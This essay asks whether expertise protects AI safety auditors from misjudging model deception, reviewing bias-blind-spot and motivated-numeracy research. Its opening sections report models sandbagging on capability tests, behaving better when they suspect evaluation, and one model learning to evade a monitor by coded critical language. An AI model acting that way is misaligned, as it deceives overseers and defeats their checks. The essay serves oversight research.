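# Why expertise may not protect safety researchers from misjudging model deception

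## What do experts have to judge when they check a model for deception?

Companies that develop AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, check their major models for hidden misbehaviour, usually before release. This includes model deception, in which a model gives its overseers a false picture of its aims, abilities or actions. For example, a model might deliberately perform below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills, because a high score would keep it from release. Researchers call this sandbagging. A low score caused by a badly worded question or a formatting error does not count, because the model did not underperform on purpose. The wider worry is subtle misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in ways that ordinary use and testing do not make obvious. Deception could keep those aims hidden.

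Some psychology experiments suggest that intelligence doesn't stop people from misjudging their own impartiality. The people who check AI models for deception are specialists whose employers choose them for their intelligence, training and experience, and it seems natural to trust them for the same reasons. Whether the experimental findings apply to them depends a good deal on what their audits involve.

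### Reading, questioning and looking inside

In an alignment audit, auditors check a model, usually before release, for unwanted aims or hidden behaviour. Most of the material is text. A transcript records what a user or test program typed, what the model answered, which commands it ran, and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote out while working towards an answer. Auditors read the transcripts and question the model to follow up on their suspicions.

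Asking a model directly may reveal little, so auditors have other techniques. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes several. An auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These are black-box techniques, which don't require access to the model's internal workings. White-box techniques use the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A researcher can break the activations down into components that a person can interpret, or alter them to push the model towards honesty and see what it then writes.

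*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists four places an overseer can look: a model's activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of how much material there is to judge. Experts read hundreds of transcripts. The company also generated tens of thousands and used AI models to help with the review, so people can have seen only a small share directly. Anthropic gave its conclusion in words, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

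The verdict is hard because the auditor has to judge why a model wrote something false as well as whether it did. Overseers also need to catch plain mistakes, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), and a mistake can look much like a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sorts deceptive behaviour by what produces it. A stick insect misleads predators by the look of its body. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any thought about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. The paper counts only behaviour like the poker player's as strategic deception, and singles it out because a model capable of it might also work around ordinary safety tests.

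In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have picked up a reflex with no plan behind it. To find out, an investigator has to vary the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, for example, is probably acting from habit. Role-play makes the judgement harder, since a model that plays a deceitful character on request may only be following instructions.

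Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and do not yet have them. Auditors therefore have little to check their verdicts against. A partial remedy is the auditing game, in which one team prepares models with known properties and another team must find those properties without being told what they are. But Smith and colleagues point out that even then, the first team knows what it trained into the model but not necessarily what the model believes or wants.

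A model may also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, its transcripts will be clean. In a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal evidence of test awareness connected to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Auditors therefore have to judge how the model would have acted if it had suspected nothing. The experts whom UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether evidence from scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving means much.

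### Who the experts are

Three groups of people help decide whether a model is deceptive. One is auditors, who design the tests, read the transcripts and write the findings. Some work for the developer and some work outside it. UK AISI, an outside auditor, placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and watched whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Outside auditors can catch problems that the developer misses. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent incidents that worried it.

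Outside evaluators usually see less than insiders do, and they work on terms that the developer has agreed to. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, it could send the model requests and had some information from Anthropic. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Limited access probably hurts a search for deception more than it hurts an assessment of ability like this one. Apollo Research, an outside auditor, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that tests of behaviour alone lose their value as models get better at telling tests from real use.

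Interpretability researchers study a model's activations. Many people place their hopes in this work because it provides evidence that does not depend on what the model writes about itself. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have begun to use simple interpretability methods in some products, but that the more advanced methods remain experimental and are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

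Senior staff may never open a transcript, but they decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to a limited set of partners, because of the large increase in its capabilities. The decision wasn't based on a finding of deception, but it shows that an assessment can keep a model from being released generally.

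Calling all these people "experts" blurs the differences between intelligence, training, experience and rank, and a person can have some of these without the others. Intelligence is what general ability tests measure. Psychologists often study it together with a liking for effortful, open-minded thinking, and call the combination cognitive sophistication. Training is instruction in methods, such as a doctorate in machine learning. Experience is the number of cases someone has worked on, and rank is a position in an organisation. Expertise in the strict sense is skill in a particular kind of task, gained by training and practice. A gifted physicist in her first week as an auditor is intelligent but doesn't yet have this expertise. A vice president who last questioned a model three years ago may not have much current skill either, despite the rank. So even a good psychological study of intelligence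 doesn't establish what practised auditors can do.

### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor can pass a deceptive model as safe (a miss) or judge a harmless model deceptive (a false alarm). Auditors seldom have proof either way, so a careful one reports a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim such as "this model is sandbagging". Someone must then decide how high that credence has to be before the company acts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigating team could win outright only if it gave at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to every harmless one. A credence of 70% on any model therefore ruled out an outright win.

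Suppose an auditor looks at five models, two of them deceptive. She rates the chance of deception at 90% and 40% for the deceptive models, and at 60%, 20% and 10% for the harmless ones. If the company blocks every model rated above 50%, it misses the deceptive model at 40% and raises a false alarm on the harmless one at 60%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well she ranks the models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. There are six pairs of one deceptive and one harmless model, and she rates the deceptive model higher in five of them, so her AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

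The AUROC does not depend on where the bar is set. If the auditor were an optimist and halved every credence, her ranking and her AUROC would not change, but all five models would pass. A bias can therefore distort an auditor's verdicts without making her worse at telling suspicious models from innocent ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases of deception when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tests a probe, a simple detector that works on a model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, one kind of deception. When its threshold was set so that only 2% of neutral conversation turns would trigger it, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. When the threshold was set for 1%, it caught 18.9%.

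The value of an expert's approval also depends on the base rate, the share of models that are deceptive. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 are, and that the auditor from the example keeps the error rates she had with the 50% bar, missing half of the deceptive models and flagging a third of the harmless ones. She will flag 335 models, of which 5 are deceptive, and pass 665, of which 5 are also deceptive. Her approval lowers the chance that a given model is deceptive only from 1% to about 0.75%. It is therefore worth very little, even though her record looks excellent because 99% of the models she approves are harmless.

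Nobody knows the true base rate, and real verdicts depend on guesses about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely" in its models. The claim is based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the nature of the training these models received, and the alignment assessment itself. Anthropic words each of these four lines of support more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its confidence comes from combining them. That is reasonable if the four can go wrong independently, but less so if the same optimism influenced all of them.

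### Biases in the judge

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued that this sort of optimism is to be expected. He wrote the argument in 2018 for a long paper on AI and human survival, removed it when a prospective coauthor objected, and published it in December 2024 as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He argues that because no mature science exists for telling whether a powerful AI system is safe, developers will fall back on intuition to interpret their experiments, and that intuition goes wrong in known ways.

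Critch chose biases that he thought had survived psychology's replication crisis. People overestimate their control over events. They grow fonder of things just because they see them often, as a team sees the model it has worked on for months. They put more effort into a failing project because of what they have already put into it, and they think misfortune is less likely to strike them than their peers. They also have trouble feeling the difference between a large harm and an enormous one, which could make their estimates of risk too high or too low.

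This list is plausible, but it rests on analogy. The studies Critch cites date from 1975 to 2007, so none of them observed anyone auditing a modern AI model. The list also omits myside bias, which may be the most relevant candidate. Myside bias means searching for and weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. It can lead researchers to miss deception or to raise false alarms. A researcher who expects a model to be safe may read an ambiguous transcript as a harmless slip, while one who has spent a career warning about deception may read it as deliberate deception.

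Even an auditor who knows all this may struggle to allow for it because of self-other biases, which are systematic differences between how people judge themselves and how they judge others. One is the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate others as more biased than oneself. People also tend to rate themselves better than average at a skill or in a virtue, which cannot be true of most people if average means the median. Psychologists also describe naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are, so that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed or biased. An auditor who thinks this way would take a colleague's doubts about her verdict as evidence of the colleague's ignorance or bias.

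The case against relying on expertise puts these pieces together in four steps:

1. Experts who check AI models share the ordinary human biases.
2. They do not see those biases in themselves.
3. Biases that they do not see go uncorrected.
4. Uncorrected biases produce wrong verdicts about models.

Each step could fail without the others. Practice at a particular task might reduce a bias that general intelligence does not. Some people who rate themselves as less biased than others may be right. If an auditor never notices her own bias, a second team with different hopes can still correct for it by rereading the transcripts, or the bias may be too small to move her credence past the threshold for a verdict. An impartial auditor can also reach a wrong verdict if a deceptive model recognises the test and behaves well, because she has no evidence of the deception.

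## Does intelligence reduce the bias blind spot?

The second step in the case against relying on expertise is that experts do not see their own biases. Psychologists have found little evidence that very intelligent people are an exception, even though they do better at most tasks that need careful thought. In two of the three main papers on the question, people who scored higher on tests of ability had slightly larger blind spots. In the third, the results pointed in both directions. All of the links are weak, and researchers disagree about whether the blind spot is a failure of self-knowledge.

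### Measuring the gap

To measure the blind spot, researchers describe a bias, ask people how much they and the average person show it, and subtract the first rating from the second. Suppose a student answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). One item describes the self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. She gives herself 3 and the average person 5, a gap of 2. Another item describes the halo effect, in which an attractive person seems nicer or more able than they are. She gives herself 4 and the average person 5, a gap of 1. For stereotyping she gives both a 3, so there is no gap. Her blind spot score is the average of the three gaps, which is 1.

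A student who rates herself as less biased than the average student may be right, so the error can only be seen across a group. If all the students at a university rate both themselves and the average student there, the two sets of ratings should have about the same average, but they don't. Some people with large measured blind spots are therefore wrong about themselves and others are right, which makes any link with intelligence hard to interpret.

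The method comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). The researchers asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, on a nine-point scale. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, a gap of 1.44. Stanford students might reasonably think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 0.80, and only four of the eight biases showed a clear gap individually. A third survey found the same tendency among 76 travellers at San Francisco airport.

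These samples were small, but later studies have supported the finding. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated effects from the 2002 work in preregistered experiments. Mandel and colleagues also found a gap for all 18 biases they tested, and surveys of forensic examiners suggest that professionals show one too. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) measured the gap in 661 Americans recruited online. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American across 14 biases, and only one person showed a clear gap in the other direction.

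### Looking inward and finding nothing

Pronin argues that the blind spot arises because people judge themselves and others on different evidence. To check themselves for bias, they search their own thoughts for a biased motive. Most biases are unconscious, so people find nothing and conclude that they were objective. They can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their actions.

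If this is right, the gap should disappear for failings that people notice in themselves. The classmates survey included three such failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Students rated themselves no better than their classmates on these, and if anything slightly worse. The airport travellers likewise claimed an advantage only for biases that are hard to notice in oneself. But these biases also tend to be more embarrassing, and the travellers claimed no advantage for the less embarrassing biases either. Pronin and colleagues could not separate the effects of unawareness and vanity in these data, and they suspect that the two reinforce each other.

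Telling people about a bias did little to make them see it in themselves. In a further study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and were asked what the most accurate and objective measures would show. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

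In the last of the 2002 studies, students judged a particular person instead of an average one. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid than her partner did. The students in these pairs then read about people's tendency to favour tests they have done well on. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence of their partner's score on the partner's opinion of the test at 4.30, and the influence of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. Most of this difference came from the students with good scores, who thought disappointment had influenced their partners' complaints about the test.

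Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, asked participants how they had arrived at their ratings of bias. Participants said they had judged their own biases more by introspection than by how people in general behave. They did not say this about their judgments of other people's biases.

*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes an experiment that manipulated what people found when they introspected. Students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to take 20% off the score of every applicant from the Northeast. Almost all opposed it, but the researchers expected Northeastern students to feel irritated and take the irritation as a sign of bias. Everyone read the plan on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that earlier participants had found the colour annoying. Northeastern students who had heard this rated themselves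 as less biased than those who had not. Both groups had the same personal stake in the policy, but those told about the colour could blame it for their irritation.

On this account, an auditor learns very little about her own impartiality by asking herself whether she wanted the model to pass and finding no such wish. She would learn more by checking her record, for example whether her decisions in unclear cases tend to go the way her employer would like.

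The introspection account has less support than the gap itself. Mandel and colleagues asked 404 people Pronin and Kugler's questions, and the participants reported relying more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. This preference was weaker when they judged themselves than when they judged others, which loosely fits the theory. But how much a person favoured introspection for herself explained only about 1% of the differences in the size of the blind spot. These questions depend on people knowing how they reached a judgement, and Pronin's own theory gives reasons to doubt that they do. The purple-paper experiment avoids this problem, so it is probably the better evidence.

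### Do abler people have a smaller gap?

*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), begins with a study in which 482 university students rated themselves and the average student at their university on seven biases. These were mainly errors of reasoning, whereas Pronin had mostly studied social biases. One was outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Another was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The students rated themselves as less biased than the average student on all seven, by 0.34 to 0.60 standard deviations, a small to medium difference.

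The researchers then compared each student's blind spot with four measures of cognitive sophistication. One was the score the student remembered getting on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Another was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The other two measures were questionnaires, one about open-minded thinking and one about need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort.

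All four measures correlated positively with the blind spot. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in people's scores on one measure that goes along with differences in their scores on the other.

| Measure | Correlation with the blind spot | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.096 | 0.9% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.119 | 1.4% |
| SAT | 0.176 | 3.1% |
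| Need for cognition | 0.260 | 6.8% |

These correlations are weak. If you pick two of the students at random, the one with the higher SAT score will have the larger blind spot about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that both scores roughly follow a bell curve. The strongest correlation, 0.260, is with enjoyment of thinking rather than ability. People who think highly of their own minds may report both that they enjoy hard problems and that they are less biased than others, so part of this correlation may reflect self-regard.

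West and colleagues chose biases that earlier research had found to be unrelated to ability, and gave the students problems designed to bring these biases out. Abler students were hardly less biased on the problems, which counts against the explanation that they are less biased and know it. The researchers favor the explanation that able people have learned to expect to beat others at mental tasks, and that the students expected the same of avoiding these biases, where ability doesn't help.

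In *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that the check was strong enough. The commenter pointed out that students with higher SAT scores did significantly better on three of the nine problems across the paper's two studies, showing less outcome bias, less myside bias, and less anchoring on one of the two anchoring problems. A single problem is a crude measure of how prone someone is to a bias, so the true advantage could be larger than it looked. The commenter also noted that these students did not claim a significantly larger advantage than other students did on outcome bias and myside bias, even though they were less prone to both. So they may have been right that they were less biased overall but wrong about which biases they were less prone to.

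That seems to me the most useful way to describe the problem for someone who hires auditors, but it is one commenter's reading of single-item tests, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

In the paper's second, smaller study, the correlation between Cognitive Reflection Test scores and the bias blind spot was 0.102, almost the same as in the first. It was not statistically significant, but a correlation that small needs about 370 participants to reach significance. Together, the two studies give fair evidence of a positive but tiny link among people like the participants.

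### Clever people are not more biased

Many people first heard of this work from Jonah Lehrer's *New Yorker* article "Why Smart People Are Stupid", in which he wrote that intelligence seems to make things worse. Readers could easily conclude from the article that clever people are more prone to bias in general.

West and colleagues state that "most biases are negatively correlated (or at least independent) with cognitive abilities", according to passages from their paper that VincentYu collected in a LessWrong discussion. This means that abler people show most biases less than others do, or about equally. The researchers call the blind spot a metabias because it is an error about biases, and they considered their result worth publishing because it departs from the usual pattern. They concluded only that ability gives no protection against the blind spot. Myside bias is another exception,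 since it has very little relation to intelligence, as Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report.

A company that hires auditors for their intelligence therefore probably gets people who make fewer errors of some kinds, but it has no reason to expect them to be better than others at noticing when they make one.

### Conflicting results

To measure reliably how large a person's blind spot is, Scopelliti and colleagues wrote 27 test items and kept 14, most of them about social biases. People who retook the test eight days later got similar scores, with a correlation of 0.80, so it seems to measure something stable about a person.

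The blind spot had no consistent relation to intelligence. Among the 248 participants who reported SAT scores, its correlation with verbal scores was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Its correlation with maths scores was −0.13, so people with better maths scores had slightly smaller blind spots. The correlation with Cognitive Reflection Test scores was −0.23 in a sample of 101, and people with more education also had smaller blind spots. Only the correlation with need for cognition, 0.16, agreed with the earlier paper. Scopelliti and colleagues also gave 100 people six tests of decision-making skill, and none had a significant relation to the blind spot.

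The results for the Cognitive Reflection Test are hard to reconcile. West and colleagues twice found a correlation of about 0.10, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop to −0.23. One possibility is that able people think they are less prone than others to errors of reasoning, because they expect to reason well, but not to social biases such as favouring their own group.

Mandel and colleagues tested this. They also fixed a weakness in earlier work, which had relied on self-reported SAT scores. People who underestimate their own bias might also overstate their scores, which would create a correlation where none exists. So the researchers gave participants a short ability test with verbal problems and visual patterns. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,057 people, recruited online in the United States and Canada.

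The first experiment used Scopelliti's own 14 items, with each participant answering half of them. The second mixed social biases with errors of reasoning. The correlation between tested ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both experiments, and the correlation between open-minded thinking and the blind spot was 0.16 in the first and 0.19 in the second. Since Scopelliti's items produced a positive correlation in the first experiment, the type of bias can't explain why Scopelliti and colleagues found a different pattern. The participants or the ability measures may have differed. Scopelliti and colleagues also asked participants to compare themselves with the average American, while Mandel and colleagues asked about the average survey respondent.

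A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variance. Both experiments found this correlation between intelligence and the gap between the two ratings, but the gap widened for different reasons. In the first, more intelligent participants rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves, and rated the average respondent about the same as others did. In the second, their self-ratings were about the same as other participants', but they rated the average respondent as more biased.

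It is not clear why the pattern switched. The second experiment used mostly different biases and put other tasks between the two sets of ratings, so either change could be responsible. But the switch is evidence against the simple explanation that intelligence makes people flatter themselves. In the second experiment, more intelligent participants did not rate themselves as any less biased than other participants rated themselves. They only rated other people as more biased. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier results were mixed, and recommend that future studies report the two ratings separately.

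The second experiment also tested whether the confidence of people with higher cognitive ability was justified. Participants answered six problems, one for each bias. Each problem had two versions that an unbiased group would answer in about the same way. For example, the average answer to the anchoring problem was about 190 for one version and 845 for the other. The difference between versions was smaller among people with higher ability for three biases: anchoring, outcome bias, and belief bias, which is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. Ability made no significant difference to the other three.

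So ability did protect people to some extent. If their ratings of themselves reflected this, people who were less prone to a bias should also have claimed a larger advantage over others on it. Mandel and colleagues found this pattern only for the halo effect, where people with larger blind spots showed less of the bias. Ability reduced three of the biases, but the reduction did not account for the larger blind spots of abler people.

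The researchers therefore rejected the idea that a large blind spot reflects real superiority. I would not go quite so far, because each person saw only one version of one problem for each bias. That is enough to show that a group is biased, but it gives a very rough score for any individual, and rough scores make real relationships harder to detect. West's check had the same weakness. None of these studies measured individuals' biases well enough to show whether their opinions of themselves were right.

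### Is the gap created by the question?

Mandel and colleagues also propose that much of the blind spot comes from how psychologists ask about it. Participants first read something like "psychologists have claimed that some people show" a certain tendency, then rate how much they and the average respondent show it. Because they have just read a claim about people in general, and not about themselves in particular, it is sensible for them to rely on it when rating the average respondent. They could therefore rate the average respondent higher than themselves even if they had no illusions about their own minds.

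This explanation predicts that ratings of others will cluster on the biased side of the scale, while self-ratings will be more spread out. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants put the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, and 50% put themselves there. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings varied more than ratings of others for every bias. The researchers also note that Pronin's first group of students in the 2002 work rated one of their parents about the same as themselves on every bias but one. If people were blind only to their own biases, they should have seen their parents' biases clearly.

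Mandel and colleagues consider this the best supported of the three explanations they tested. But they did not run the obvious test, which is to vary the wording and see whether the gap changes, and their two predictions would also come true for other reasons. People know a lot about themselves and differ in their opinions of themselves, so self-ratings would probably vary whatever the introduction said. People may also be as reluctant to see bias in their families as in themselves, which could explain the parent ratings.

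Two of Pronin's results don't fit the conversational explanation well. Her classmates survey also described procrastination and the planning fallacy as general tendencies, but students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on these, as they should have if the description were enough to create a gap. In the social intelligence study, students judged a partner they had met, with the partner's score and opinions in front of them. They still saw more bias in the partner than in themselves, though this difference was modest and came from only 15 pairs.

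I suspect the wording inflates the gap but doesn't create all of it. Its effect on the link with intelligence is less clear. More able participants might have understood the descriptions better and applied them more faithfully to the average respondent. That would fit the second experiment, where more able participants rated others more harshly, but not the first, where ability was almost unrelated to ratings of others.

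### Advice and training

Scopelliti and colleagues found that people's blind spot scores weakly predict some of their behaviour, which suggests that the blind spot is not only a quirk of questionnaires.

They first checked whether people with large blind spots simply think well of themselves. They asked 156 people to compare themselves with others at two easy tasks, using a computer mouse and copying text, and two hard ones, programming and juggling. People with larger blind spots rated themselves higher than other participants did on the easy tasks but lower on the hard ones. Vanity would have raised both ratings. These people seem instead to judge by their own experience ("I can't juggle") and forget that most other people can't juggle either.

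In the advice study, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess, they saw what they believed was another participant's guess and could change their own. Someone who guessed 10 pounds, saw a guess of 20, and changed his answer to 12 would have moved a fifth of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. People whose blind spots were one standard deviation below the average gave advice a weight of 0.223, and those one standard deviation above gave it 0.164, so both groups mostly kept to their own guesses.

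An auditor with a large blind spot might discount a colleague's objections in the same way. But the advice in this study was a number from a stranger who gave no reasons and had no known skill at guessing weights. A colleague's objection is much harder to ignore when they can point to a suspicious line in a transcript.

The training study dealt with the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining someone's behavior by their character when their situation would explain it just as well. Auditors risk a similar error when they decide whether a model lied because of its aims or because of the scenario they put it in. Scopelliti and colleagues gave some of their 297 participants a short text that described the error and how to correct for it. The rest read an unrelated text about trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error.

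The training reduced errors overall but had no significant effect on people with blind spot scores above 2.55. In the researchers' earlier samples, the average score was 1.48, with a standard deviation of 0.95. If scores in this study were similar, only about one person in eight was above 2.55, and the training helped most of the others. A press release from Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, made the problem sound more common than that by saying that people with a high bias blind spot are "least likely to learn" from such training.

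The researchers concluded that a large blind spot may be a barrier to correcting one's biases, but their regression results allow another explanation. Among people who read the unrelated text, each additional point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors, so the training had fewer errors to correct in people with large blind spots. Among those who had the training, the size of the blind spot made almost no difference to the number of errors. For this one bias, people who thought they were less biased than average had some reason to think so.

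## Does reasoning ability strengthen the defence of one's own view?

A person with a large blind spot can still judge evidence fairly. Some researchers have gone further and claimed that ability makes people's judgements of evidence more one-sided, because clever people are better at finding reasons to reject what they don't want to believe. If that were true of auditors, choosing them for intelligence could do harm. But the best-known experiment behind the claim has replicated poorly, including in a large study that addressed the original researchers' main objection to earlier failed replications. A more modest finding, that ability does little to reduce myside bias unless someone warns people to set their opinions aside, has held up better.

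### How ability could make bias worse

Suppose an auditor hopes that a model is safe, and a test suggests that it lied about deleting a file. She doesn't like the result, so she goes back through the logs and discovers that the model told the truth, and that another program restored the file afterwards. A less able auditor with the same hopes might have searched just as long without finding this. When the next test shows no sign of lying, the first auditor moves on and never notices that the test program failed to give the model a file to delete.

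She made no mistake with the test that went badly, but she was biased in where she spent her effort. Her skill increases the effect of that bias because her extra effort finds real errors. Suppose 20 test results are wrong. Ten are false alarms, which make the model look deceptive when it was honest, and 10 are misses, which make it look honest when it was deceptive. She corrects 8 false alarms and no misses, which leaves 2 false alarms and 10 misses. A less able colleague with the same hopes corrects only 2 false alarms, which leaves 8 false alarms and 10 misses. The abler auditor is left with fewer errors, 12 instead of 18, but a much larger share of them are misses.

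Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why people might treat political evidence this way. One voter's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, so being wrong does her no harm, but she could lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them. She has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, and if she is good with evidence, she can use that skill to keep agreeing. They call this identity-protective cognition, and expect it only on the rare factual questions where a person's answer signals group membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

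This theory's prediction for an auditor is unclear. Her verdict can affect whether a company releases a model, so her mistakes can have consequences that a single voter's do not. But she may also care what her colleagues think of her.

### Skin cream and gun control

To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of made-up results. One version described a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. The last column below, which participants did not see, gives the comparison they needed to make.

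| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. Answering it requires comparing rates, and the cream's users did worse, with 75% of the 298 getting better compared with 84% of the 128 people who didn't use it. The raw counts can seem to favour the cream because far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and most of the people who got better had used it (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores how patients fared without the cream, and the second ignores that more than twice as many people used it as did not.

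Another version swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers showed that the cream worked. Two more versions were about crime instead of rashes, and compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. Each participant saw only one version. Participants also answered nine questions that measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a disposition to use it carefully. The researchers combined each participant's party and ideology into a single scale from liberal to conservative.

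59% of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than guessing, because both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. Numeracy helped a great deal in the skin cream version, where about 75% of people in the top tenth of numeracy scores answered correctly. In the gun control versions, only 57% of the top tenth did.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely partisans were to get the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it went against it. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the motivated numeracy effect. Its margin of error was 16 points either way, so the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The skin cream versions produced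 no meaningful partisan gap at either level of numeracy.

The researchers also estimated how much a partisan gained from high numeracy in each gun control version.

| Partisans | What the data showed | Gain from high numeracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | Crime rose with the ban (welcome) | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | Crime fell with the ban (welcome) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | Crime fell with the ban (unwelcome) | 3 (±16) |
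| Liberal Democrats | Crime rose with the ban (unwelcome) | 11 (±20) |

This fits the mechanism. Numerate people kept working when a quick look at the table suggested an unwelcome answer, and they found that the correct answer was the welcome one. When a quick look suggested a welcome answer, they tended to stop there and get it wrong. The pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that people ignored the numbers and gave their party's answer. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones when the correct answer was welcome.

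However, the estimated gain from numeracy was positive in all four cases. The gap between the two sides grew because more numerate people did better when the correct answer was welcome, not because they did worse when it was unwelcome. So even if the result is reliable, it gives a company no reason to prefer less able auditors. It suggests that, among auditors who hope a model is safe, the more able will raise fewer false alarms than the less able but miss about as many deceptive models.

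### The result has mostly failed to replicate

Persson, Andersson and colleagues published their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). According to Yu and Opfer in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), they did not find a general interaction between numeracy and ideology. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand list the replication among studies with mixed results in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). But Maguire, Persson and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the replication, describe it as a failure to find the effect in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022).

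Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, an Australian study of climate change, against six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found motivated reasoning in general, but it was no stronger among numerate people. It also found that numerate participants were biased when they produced an answer but not when they evaluated reasons for it. In Baker, Patel and colleagues' *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020), more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics. A Swedish study by Lind and colleagues, using data about immigration and crime, found that numeracy reduced the bias.

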